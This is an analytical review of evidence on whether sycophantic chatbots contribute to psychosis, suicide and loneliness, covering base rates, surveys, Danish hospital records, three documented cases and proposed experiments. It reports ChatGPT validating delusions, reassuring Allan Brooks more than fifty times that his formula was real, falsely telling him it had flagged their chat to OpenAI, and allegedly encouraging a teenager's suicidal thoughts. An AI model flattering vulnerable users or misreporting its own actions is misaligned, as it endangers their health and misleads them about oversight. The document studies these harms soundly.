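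The version of Cheng and colleagues' research published in *Science* in March 2026 adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants. It again reports that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts. Other research suggests that such effects can build up. In experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2025), summarized in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, repeated interaction with AI amplified people's biases, though Dohnány and colleagues note that those systems were not chatbots.

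None of this directly tests what happens to someone in a crisis. Cheng and colleagues chose conflicts that were minor, to avoid distressing participants, and ambiguous, so that people could change their minds. A delusion is far harder to change, and contradicting it often fails even in therapy. A critical chatbot that makes someone reconsider a family quarrel may therefore do little for a man who is certain he is being watched. A chatbot that agrees with him might still affect him in other ways, such as making him more willing to act on the belief or less willing to listen to his family.

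The results are more relevant to the weeks before a belief becomes fixed, when a person is still asking whether a coincidence means anything. The bereaved woman who asked ChatGPT about her brother may have been at that stage for part of the night. Age, personality and attitudes to AI made no detectable difference to how strongly agreement affected participants, so people don't have to be unusually gullible to be influenced. But the researchers did not study how sleep loss or emerging psychosis changes the effect. They also measured what people said they would do after one short conversation, not what they did.

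## Selection effects, base rates and reverse causation

Most evidence about psychosis and suicide comes from people who chose how much to use a chatbot and whose cases somebody noticed. Chatbots could therefore appear to cause crises even if their replies harmed nobody.

Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so many people will, by coincidence, fall ill while using one. People who are already vulnerable may also use chatbots more than others do. An illness that has already begun may cause heavy chatbot use, which is reverse causation. Journalists, lawyers and support groups mostly hear about the worst cases, which is selective reporting.

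If coincidence explained all the cases, heavy users would fall ill no more often than light users. If vulnerable people choose heavy use, or if illness causes it, heavy users will fall ill more often. The symptoms come before the heavy use only if illness causes it, which is reverse causation. Selective reporting affects which cases become known without changing who falls ill.

### How many users would fall ill anyway

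A large meta-analysis published before ChatGPT existed put the incidence of psychotic disorders at 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. ChatGPT has roughly 800 million weekly users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. If they fall ill at the average rate, the expected number of new cases is:

800,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 = 212,800 a year

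Even if chatbots had no effect, we would expect about 580 users a day to become psychotic. If 1% of users have a conversation lasting several hours on any given day, then by chance about six people a day, or more than 2,000 a year, would become psychotic on the same day as such a conversation. A few cases with striking timing are therefore weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis. The number of known cases is also weak evidence. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300, or about one for every 700 users we would expect to become psychotic in a single year without any chatbot effect.

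But the calculation doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because any harm they cause would add to these cases. The table gives some hypothetical effects, assuming the heaviest users would otherwise have an average risk.

| Effect of chatbots on users' risk | Extra cases a year | Total cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 212,800 |
| Triples it for the heaviest 1% of users | 4,256 | 217,056 |
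| Raises it by 10% for everyone | 21,280 | 234,080 |
| Doubles it for everyone | 212,800 | 425,600 |

The meta-analysis has a margin of error from 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, or 176,000 to 253,600 cases among ChatGPT's users. Every total in the table except the last falls within that range. Chatbots could cause more than 21,000 extra cases of psychosis each year, and the total would still be within it.

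The real baseline is even less certain because rates differ widely between countries, and ChatGPT's users may differ in age from the populations in the meta-analysis. Another estimate, about 50 new cases per 100,000 people, would nearly double the expected number.

### Would a real effect already be visible?

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Kasper Møller Nielsen of the University of Copenhagen and Lucy Osler of the University of Exeter doubt that chatbots make people psychotic who would otherwise have stayed well. Given how popular chatbots are, they write, "we might expect to see significantly higher rates of clinical incidents" if this were happening. They think it more likely that chatbots aggravate existing problems, and that people's vulnerabilities may have drawn them into intense use.

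Nielsen and Osler cite no figures on clinical rates. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, offers some informal support for their view in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). After reading news reports of such cases, he expected a wave of patients at his clinic, but it never came. However, *Technological folie à deux*, by Dohnány and colleagues, reports that two of the psychiatrists who wrote it have seen patients with emerging psychosis or mania whose chatbot use resembled the reported cases.

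Both experiences could be typical. If a clinic sees 100 new patients with psychosis a year, a 10% rise would add ten, and its numbers would often vary by that much from year to year anyway.

The same problem affects whole regions. The Central Denmark Region has about 1.4 million inhabitants, so the pooled rate implies about 372 new cases a year. A 10% rise in everyone's risk would add about 37 cases, but chance alone would make two ordinary years differ by at least that many about one time in six. If only half the inhabitants used chatbots and only their risk rose, the increase would be about 19 cases, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about half the time.

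Chance matters much less in the figures for a large country, where a 10% rise would stand out, but the cause would be hard to identify. Changes in drug use, diagnosis or access to care could also raise the number of recorded cases, or hide a rise caused by chatbots.

Some harms would hardly affect these rates. Incidence counts only new cases, so it leaves out people with a known illness whose delusions get worse, which is the harm Nielsen and Osler find most plausible. If chatbots made illnesses start a few months early, the yearly number of new cases would soon return to normal. Nielsen and Osler also suggest that many of the reported cases may be acute and transient psychotic disorder, which begins suddenly and often clears up within weeks. Some people with this disorder might recover before seeing a specialist.

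The argument from clinical rates is stronger against a large and widespread effect. If chatbots doubled the risk for half the Danish region's inhabitants, new cases would rise from about 372 to about 559 a year, and psychiatrists would probably notice. The argument is therefore some reason to doubt that chatbots often cause psychosis in ordinary users, but little reason to doubt a modest effect or one concentrated in a small group.

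### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The percentages below are OpenAI's estimates of the share of its users who show signs of a crisis, from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder converted them into numbers of people.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
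| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures estimate prevalence, meaning how many people show a sign in a given week. They don't measure harm, because someone can show signs of psychosis whether ChatGPT made them worse, helped them or had no effect. We also can't add up the weeks to get a yearly total, since the same person may appear in many of them. Some people also appear in more than one row.

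The weekly figure of 560,000 isn't directly comparable with the 212,800 new cases a year, because it includes mania and people who have been ill for years. Roughly 1 person in 250 has a psychotic disorder at any given time, which would be 3.2 million of ChatGPT's users. The weekly figure can be lower than that without ChatGPT's users being unusually healthy, because many people with a psychotic disorder are well on medication or use ChatGPT only for unrelated tasks, such as finding recipes.

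False alarms could also make up much of the total. OpenAI compares its detection to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 5 users in every 10,000 show real signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system detects 4 of them. If it also wrongly flags 3 of the other 9,995, it will flag 7 in 10,000, or 0.07%. Three of those seven would be false alarms, even though the system was right about more than 99.9% of healthy users.

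To estimate harm, we would first need to know how ChatGPT replied to these people. OpenAI says its October 2025 update reduced inadequate replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but doesn't say how common they were before. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 60% of replies to 21%, or from 2% to 0.7%. Even if we knew the exact number of bad replies, we wouldn't know how many changed what happened to the user.

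### Patient records in Denmark

Danish researchers searched hospital records instead of relying on cases chosen by the press. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including common misspellings. The search covered more than 10 million notes from September 2022 to June 2025 and found 181 notes about 126 patients.

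Two researchers independently judged whether each note was compatible with harm from a chatbot, then settled disagreements by discussion. They identified 38 patients with such notes. The main problem was delusions in 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five. They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

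The 38 patients are 0.07% of those whose records the researchers searched, but this percentage does not measure the rate of harm. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search could find only what they happened to write down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, believes there are far more undetected cases. Notes about chatbots became more common over time, which he attributes partly to growing awareness among staff.

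Some of the 38 may not have been harmed by anything a chatbot wrote. The researchers counted cases where a chatbot was the object of a delusion, so a man who believed that ChatGPT was spying on him could be included even if ChatGPT had repeatedly told him that it wasn't.

These records are good evidence that such cases exist outside newspapers and lawsuits. But they can't separate a chatbot's effect from the course of the illness, and the researchers say they have not shown a causal link.

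### Do vulnerable people use chatbots more?

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of Americans aged 18 to 25. Participants completed a 21-item questionnaire about early symptoms of psychosis and how distressing these were. Of the 846 who had used a chatbot or similar AI tool, 241 scored high enough to count as at elevated risk. People at elevated risk were no more likely to have tried these tools, but they used them more often and in more personal ways.

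| Answer | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Starts six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| Usually spends more than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Sees an AI system as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Sees an AI system as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Sees an AI system as a romantic partner | 6.6% | 2.6% |

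The difference in session length could easily be due to chance, although the paper's abstract lists it among the significant results. So there is evidence that people at risk return to chatbots more often, but not that they have longer sessions.

Heavy chatbot use can be misleadingly linked to illness if people already at elevated risk use chatbots more. In one survey, 47% of those who used chatbots several times a day were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of the rest. Suppose, hypothetically, that chatbots have no effect, and that 2% of people at elevated risk have a crisis each year, compared with 0.2% of everyone else. About 1.05% of the frequent users would then have a crisis, compared with 0.67% of the others. Someone comparing the two groups might conclude that frequent use raises the risk by more than half.

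Buck and Maheux also asked about delusion-like experiences involving AI. In the elevated-risk group, 17.0% agreed that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them, compared with 3.1% of the low-risk group. The elevated-risk group was also more likely to agree that AI can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful (28.2% versus 8.8%).

People who already feel persecuted may be more likely to agree with a statement about persecution that mentions AI. Some of the questionnaire's statements describe views that aren't clearly delusional, such as that AI systems use people's data to influence world events. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that their measures may overlap, and that a survey taken at one time can't show whether symptoms lead to chatbot use or the reverse. The participants were paid volunteers from an online platform. A high score is not a diagnosis, and most of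 the 28% who scored high will probably never develop a psychotic disorder.

### When the illness comes first

Mania can make someone sleep very little, talk constantly and make grand plans. A chatbot will answer at night, when friends are asleep, so a sudden rise in use could be an early symptom. Psychosis can also increase use if it makes a person withdraw from others. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated and lonely, which can lead to more frequent or longer conversations with chatbots.

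In one published case, it is fairly clear that the delusions came before the heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission, and who avoided drinking water because he feared it would dissolve them. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication, but six weeks later he had improved little. By then he had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

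His heavy chatbot use cannot have caused an illness that doctors had already diagnosed. It could still have slowed his recovery, for instance if the chatbot encouraged his beliefs while his doctors were treating them. But if the illness was not responding to treatment, it might have made him more isolated and so increased his chatbot use.

Drugs can also be the main cause of a user's psychosis. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors that affected their patient's behavior, cooperation with treatment and worsening mental state, but not the primary cause of the psychosis.

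Whether chatbot use or symptoms came first is harder to establish when the only record is someone's memory. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* draws on 185 written reports of harm, in which people had typically used chatbots for 12 months and had symptoms for 4. This is weak evidence that chatbot use came first, because only 64 reports gave the length of use and 84 the length of symptoms, and these may be different people. Someone may also have used ChatGPT for homework for eight months and started talking to it all night only after falling ill. Families often notice a psychotic illness some time after it begins, which would make the symptoms seem to start later than they did.

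Sleep loss, which appears in 15.7% of the reports, is especially hard to classify as a cause or an effect. It can be a symptom of mania and can also make mania worse, and an absorbing conversation can keep a healthy person awake. If a user stays up talking to a chatbot and is manic by morning, the illness may have caused the conversation, the conversation may have caused the sleep loss that triggered the illness, or both.

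### Heavy use and loneliness

Researchers have studied loneliness more directly, since it is common enough to measure in a few hundred people. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies from OpenAI and MIT in which heavy chatbot users were lonelier, more isolated and more emotionally dependent. A subset of very isolated participants accounted for most of this association. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, or time with chatbots may replace time with people. One of the studies was a randomized trial, but that settles the question only if the researchers randomly assigned how much people used the chatbot.

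Surveying the same people several times can show which change comes first. Folk and Dunn, in a preprint that Buck and Maheux cite, report that turning to AI for companionship predicted more loneliness four months later. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) similarly reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with people.

Other results are mixed. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Students who felt more supported by chatbots tended to become more socially anxious, and more anxious students tended to become lonelier. Through this path, one standard deviation more support predicted only 0.038 standard deviations more loneliness. But support also directly predicted slightly *less* loneliness, by about 0.9 points on the loneliness scale for each standard deviation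 of support. The researchers describe these as predictions, not effects. A breakup between two surveys, for example, could make a student both lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot.

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human connections. Among users, however, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. This was a single survey, so selection could explain both results. Older people who try an AI companion may be more outgoing to begin with, and the loneliest of them may then come to depend on it.

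*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoids this problem by randomly assigning 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games for three weeks. Chatting had no overall effect on their loneliness, social health or relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

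People who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. But the researchers could not randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed, so selection could explain this part of the result.

The trial is evidence against a large average effect on loneliness over three weeks, but with about 90 people per group, it would probably have missed a difference much smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. It offers no useful evidence about psychosis. At the pooled incidence rate, the chance that anyone in a group that size would develop a psychotic disorder in three weeks is about 1 in 700, so the trial could not have detected even a tenfold increase in risk.

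### How cases become known

The 185 reports of harm came through the Human Line Project's website. Like the 19 users' chat logs, they leave out people who came to no harm. The researchers therefore treat the reports as an early warning, not as evidence of how common such harm is or what caused it.

The reports also differ depending on who wrote them. An earlier psychiatric diagnosis appears in 54.7% of the accounts from users but 8.9% of those from relatives, partners and others, whose form had no question about earlier diagnoses. This second group also described the crisis as a first mental illness more often, in about 59% of accounts compared with 32% of users' accounts. The real proportion of people with no psychiatric history may therefore be lower than the second group's accounts suggest.

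Direct questions can increase how often people report something. The relatives' form included questions about whether the person had become isolated and whether they had called the AI conscious or alive. The share reporting isolation was 54 percentage points higher among relatives than among users. Some of that gap may come from the question, and some from families noticing a withdrawal that the user didn't see as a problem.

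In the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. This timing fits the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the expansion of ChatGPT's memory, both in April. It could also reflect how the reports were collected, because the Human Line Project began collecting them in August 2025 and people are more likely to report recent harm. The number of chatbot users was also growing. To use the dates as evidence that GPT-4o contributed to the harm, researchers would have to show a larger rise than these factors would produce.

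### Why selection is only part of the explanation

Selective reporting can make validation look much more common than it is. Suppose a chatbot validates the delusions of one in twenty deluded users, and only those users contact a journalist. Every reported case would then involve validation, even though the other 19 in twenty got a better reply. But this selection happens after the chatbot replies, so it cannot explain why the chatbot validated the one in twenty.

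The user's vulnerability can't fully explain the reply, since different models replied very differently to the same messages from harmed users. It helps explain how much the reply affected the user.

But a chatbot could still have a large effect on a user who was already vulnerable. Dohnány and colleagues give reasons to expect a larger effect on vulnerable people than on others. People with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence, so a single reassuring reply might convince them more than it would convince others. Socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it won't reject them, and then have fewer conversations in which another person might question their beliefs. These predictions come from earlier research on mental illness, not from measurements of how patients respond to chatbots.

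A chatbot could do more harm to vulnerable people than to others even if it raised everyone's risk by the same proportion. Suppose validating replies raise the risk of a crisis by half. Among people whose yearly risk is 0.02%, the risk rises to 0.03%, which adds one crisis per 10,000 people. Among people whose yearly risk is 2%, it rises to 3%, which adds 100.

If vulnerable people tend to choose heavy use, more of them receive validating replies. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 22.0% of the elevated-risk group used chatbots several times a day, compared with 13.4% of all participants who had used these tools. The frequent users thus included about 64% more people at elevated risk than they would have if risk and frequency were unrelated. This selection makes heavy use look more dangerous than it is, but it can also increase the harm a validating chatbot does.

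OpenAI cites Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts in its defense. They make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but also that a harmful reply would have affected him.

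## Three documented cases weighed against the four explanations

Surveys and hospital records rarely show what came first for a given person. Three cases have records detailed enough to try to work out the order: the published report on the woman who looked for her dead brother, the transcript of Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT, and the court filings about Adam Raine. In each case, it matters what the user brought to the conversation, what the chatbot added first, whether it kept its position when challenged, and what else was changing at the time.

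The explanations predict different things. If approval is the main cause, the chatbot should tell users what they hope to hear, even when they ask for an honest opinion. If imitation is the main cause, its replies should follow the genre of the conversation and add new plot. If steering is the main cause, the important ideas should appear in the user's messages before they appear in the chatbot's. Selection implies that the crisis was already under way or would have come without the chatbot's replies, and it predicts nothing about the replies themselves.

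### The woman who looked for her brother

The woman Pierre and colleagues call Ms. A worked in medicine, had a history of depression, anxiety and ADHD, and took an antidepressant (venlafaxine) and a stimulant (methylphenidate). She knew how language models work but first used a chatbot after a stretch on call that left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit". That sleep loss came first, so the chatbot can't have caused it. But she then spent another sleepless night talking to GPT-4o, and without it she might have gone to bed.

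The central idea was hers. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". ChatGPT expressed some caution, telling her that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and said "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she grew more convinced, it told her that she wasn't crazy and that a door was waiting for her to knock "in the right rhythm".

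Steering explains a lot here, since she supplied both the belief and the request for "magical realism energy". The door and the rhythm look more like imitation, because a story in that genre would add details like these. The approval explanation has less support, because a chatbot geared only toward her approval would have been unlikely to mention the limits of digital resurrection. One with a milder bias, though, might mention them and then agree with her anyway.

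The published report doesn't include the message she sent just before "You're not crazy". If she had asked whether she was losing her mind, ChatGPT was dismissing a doubt she had raised herself, and steering would explain the reply less well.

Her relapse is less of a natural experiment than it first appears, because her medication, chatbot use and sleep all changed before it. In hospital, doctors paused her stimulant, tapered her antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. The last, cariprazine, helped. Her delusions cleared and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and asked it for therapy. Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed she was in contact with her brother.

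| | First episode | In hospital | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Severe loss | Sleep medication as needed | Little sleep |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Paused | Taking it again |
| Antidepressant | Taking it | Tapered | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Cariprazine | Stopped |
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, which encouraged the delusion | Use not recorded | GPT-5, with little encouragement |

Chatbot use preceded both episodes, but so did sleep loss and the stimulant, and she was taking no antipsychotic either time. Several things changed before she recovered and had changed back by the time she relapsed. To isolate the effect of one, we would need a period in which only that one changed, such as a sleepless week on the stimulant without a chatbot. She may well have worked nights on methylphenidate before without becoming psychotic, which would suggest the chatbot mattered more, but the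 case report doesn't cover this.

Her diagnosis also affects how much weight to give the drugs as a cause. Pierre and colleagues think she had either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fueled by lack of sleep, and her doctors had not ruled out bipolar disorder. Antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, so restarting venlafaxine while stopping the antipsychotic could have been enough to make her ill again.

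The chatbot's behavior is the only factor in the table that clearly differed between the two episodes. ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues write that the second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, and they count this as support for the view that chatbots coincide with delusions more than they cause them. She also came to believe that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone, which is hard to explain by flattery.

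So validation probably wasn't necessary for the relapse, but it may have mattered in the first episode. Someone who has already had a delusion may return to it with much less prompting. Pierre and colleagues reviewed her logs from before the first admission and concluded that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role", unlike the televisions and radios that feature in other patients' delusions. They don't describe a similar review of the logs from before the second admission.

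### Allan Brooks and the formula

Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, in an account for a psychiatry podcast, describe Brooks as a 47-year-old father in Toronto who had no psychiatric history and first used ChatGPT to discuss thought experiments. He came to believe that he had found a world-changing mathematical formula, that the technology the world relies on was in imminent danger, and that its fate depended on what he did next.

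The record is unusually complete because Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, got the whole transcript from Brooks. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* dates the episode to 21 days in May 2025 and describes the transcript as longer than all seven Harry Potter books. Nolan (2025), in *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, an article in Fortune's Chinese edition, puts it at a million words over 300 hours. That averages more than 14 hours a day, which leaves little time to sleep or to talk with people who might have disagreed.

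Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT for reality checks, one of which began, "You're not just hyping me up, right". Jutla and colleagues report that ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real. This is the best evidence for the approval explanation in any of the three cases, because a chatbot that simply followed his instructions should have examined the mathematics, whereas ChatGPT gave him the answer he hoped for.

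His wording encouraged reassurance, since a question that ends in "right" prompts a yes. Imitation could contribute too, because characters in stories about unrecognized genius usually turn out to be correct. The fifty answers were also not independent. If ChatGPT had judged the question afresh each time, with a one-in-ten chance of saying no, it would have given fifty reassurances in a row only about once in 200 attempts. Either it was almost certain to say yes from the start, or each yes made the next one more likely. The first few reality checks in the transcript are therefore more informative than the later ones.

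Adler found that ChatGPT had also repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Customer-service agents often write that they have passed a complaint on, so the model could have learned the phrase from text, but raters may also like being told that something has been done. The claim could also have affected the outcome, because Brooks would have had less reason to ask anyone at OpenAI whether his case was real if he believed the company already knew about it.

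Fortune (2025), citing the New York Times, reports that Brooks stopped believing in his idea with help from Google's Gemini. This is hard to interpret because more than the model changed. Gemini's input didn't include three weeks of enthusiastic replies from ChatGPT, and Brooks may have described the idea more neutrally when introducing it to Gemini. A new conversation with the same version of ChatGPT might have changed his mind just as well.

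Brooks gave up his belief after a computer program disagreed with it, which also counts against selection. By the psychiatric definition, a delusion survives contrary evidence, and a manic episode doesn't usually stop because of a program's disagreement. His belief seems to have depended on ChatGPT continuing to confirm it, much like the beliefs of the rational user in the simulations who trusts a flatterer. But he worried afterwards that he had an undiagnosed disorder, and spending 14 hours a day on a grand project could itself be a symptom of mania. Family members' notes on how he was sleeping and behaving in April would help settle this.

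The flattering GPT-4o update can't explain his case, since OpenAI had withdrawn it by the end of April. ChatGPT's expanded memory, introduced in April, may have contributed. The chatbot's manner could also persuade people who didn't share his hopes. Adler began to doubt his own expertise while reading the conversation, Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*.

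Brooks is now suing OpenAI. In a petition attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), his lawyers allege that ChatGPT's "heightened sycophancy", memory, humanlike manner and constant availability, among other features, are to blame. The lawsuit gives him a stake in how people read his transcript, but the transcript is a far better record than the selected quotations in most lawsuits.

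### Adam Raine: the complaint and OpenAI's answer

Adam's parents filed their *Complaint* (2025) on August 26, 2025. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Some of their side's figures come from the *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* summarizes OpenAI's formal answer, which gives the company's position. Everything in the table is a party's claim that no court has tested at trial.

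| Question | The family's side alleges | OpenAI responds |
|---|---|---|
| What did Adam bring? | Schoolwork at first, then growing distress | Suicidal thoughts since age 11, made worse by a higher dose of medication, and cries for help that people ignored |
| What did ChatGPT add? | It validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and discouraged him from confiding in his family | It directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times |
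| Did it hold its line? | It kept the conversation going while self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold | The complaint quotes his chats selectively |
| What caused his death? | A defective product | Not ChatGPT, or else his misuse of it |

Many of these claims could be true together. A chatbot can give a crisis number and endorse a reason for despair in the same reply, or give the number a hundred times in the early months and then stop. We would need to know what share of his suicidal messages got a referral, and what else ChatGPT wrote in those replies.

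The Center for Humane Technology also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. This doesn't prove that the chatbot led him toward suicide, because chatbots usually write much more than their users, and a reply that names a suicide prevention line counts as a mention. If OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals is right, those replies may have added many mentions. The order of the messages would be better evidence of who led whom.

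OpenAI's account of Adam's history has a similar complication. It relies on what he told ChatGPT about his earlier suicidal thoughts, his medication and the people who had ignored him. If he did write those things, they support the selection explanation, but they also gave ChatGPT reason to reply more cautiously.

On the question of misuse, OpenAI points out that its terms prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Breaking the rule doesn't prove that a user's messages forced a particular reply. For steering to be the main explanation, the logs would have to show ChatGPT refusing or disagreeing until Adam found wording that changed its answer.

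The approval explanation is just as hard to assess from the filings. The family's claim that ChatGPT's design encouraged dependence would fit it, but chat logs don't record which responses training rewarded. Adam also died about two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, so OpenAI's admission about that update reveals little about the model he used. Records of how OpenAI trained and scored the earlier versions would be more useful.

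The logs that OpenAI cites in its answer are under seal, so outsiders can't check how either side chose its excerpts. On the evidence now available, selection is the best-supported explanation for why Adam was in danger.

### Where the litigation stands

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI, including those brought by the Raine family and Brooks, proceed together. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused the cases until a judge was assigned to manage them.

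By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). On December 1, The San Francisco Focal reported 33 coordinated suits (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). None of these steps decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

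A verdict might not settle why ChatGPT replied as it did, either. The Raines argue in part that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A jury could agree without deciding whether the fault lay in raters' preferences or in the text the model learned from. But the lawsuits could reveal training records and complete logs that researchers have never seen.

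### Comparing the three cases

The ratings below are judgments about the evidence for each explanation. The ratings for approval, imitation and steering concern the chatbot's replies, while those for selection concern the crisis.

| Case | Approval | Imitation | Steering | Selection | Missing record that could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. A | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong | The full log with times, and how she had coped with earlier sleepless nights |
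| Brooks | Moderate to strong | Moderate | Weak to moderate | Weak | Answers to his reality checks from the same ChatGPT version in a new chat |
| Raine | Unclear | Weak | Unclear | Moderate to strong | The complete sealed log, in order |

Counting the ratings in each column would not show which cause is more common, because the kind of record influences which explanation looks strong. Psychiatrists write down drugs, sleep and family history, so a case report contains plenty of possible evidence for selection. Brooks could hand over his transcript and explain it because he had recovered, and people who recover when someone contradicts them are the least likely to have had a lasting illness. In a lawsuit, the lawyers suing the company look for faults in its product, and its defenders look for faults in how the customer used it.

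Long conversations are also more likely to leave detailed records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering causes 80% of harmful replies, mostly in short chats that nobody saves, and that approval causes the other 20%, mostly in conversations that last for weeks. If the long conversations are 20 times as likely to leave a detailed record, approval will account for about 83% of the well-documented cases. Someone who studied only those cases would wrongly conclude that approval causes more harmful replies than steering, however carefully they read each transcript.

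## Research designs that can tell the explanations apart

Each of the three cases happened once, and several things changed at the same time, so reading the transcripts more closely can't fully separate the causes. Researchers can separate them with an experiment that changes only one thing, if the explanations predict different results from that change. The table gives these predictions in their simplest form. The predictions from approval, imitation and steering are about what the chatbot will write, while the prediction from selection is about how common crises will be.

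| What researchers change | Approval | Imitation | Steering | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training stage | Less validation if ratings stop rewarding agreement | Less validation if supportive talk and fiction leave the training text | Little change | Crises as common as before |
| The model | More validation from models trained harder on approval | More validation from models trained on more such text | Little difference between models | Crises as common as before |
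| The user's steering (removed) | Much validation remains | Less validation if the genre changes too | Validation mostly disappears | No prediction |
| The chatbot's earlier replies (replaced) | Little change | Less validation, with less of a story to continue | Little change | No prediction |
| Exposure, among similar people | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Crises equally common with and without it |

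Comparing models can provide evidence that steering isn't the only cause, but it can't distinguish approval from imitation. The fourth row is also somewhat ambiguous, because the approval explanation would predict less validation there too if raters rewarded chatbots for being consistent.

### Matched training runs

The completed checkpoint studies couldn't fully separate approval from imitation, because other chatbots had written or judged much of the training data.

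A cleaner experiment would start with copies of one base model whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT. Researchers would fine-tune half of the copies on replies written by people, including peer support and fiction, and the other half on the same amount of human writing that excludes peer support and fiction. Every copy would then go through preference training on human ratings of paired replies. For some copies, researchers would drop pairs until the more agreeable reply won exactly half the time. For the rest, they would drop the same number of pairs at random.

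Both groups need preference training because this stage can increase agreement even when it doesn't reward agreement, as with OLMo 3. If researchers compared copies of a model with and without preference training, they might wrongly attribute that increase to approval.

If approval is the main cause, balancing the ratings should remove most of the validation. If imitation is the main cause, leaving out the peer support and fiction should remove most of it. The formula for preference training predicts more specifically that unbalanced ratings will add more validation in the copies that learned from supportive text than in the others, unless those copies already agree almost every time.

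Two training runs on the same data can produce different results by chance, so researchers should train each version several times. They should also test each version on long conversations, where a small bonus for agreement may matter most. Varying the pretraining text would test imitation more directly, but each version would need its own expensive pretraining run. To measure how much thumbs-up ratings contributed to GPT-4o's behavior, OpenAI would have to retrain it without them.

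### Factorial replay

DelusionEval tests different models on the same conversation history. Factorial replay tests one model on edited versions of a history, changing the user's messages and the chatbot's messages separately.

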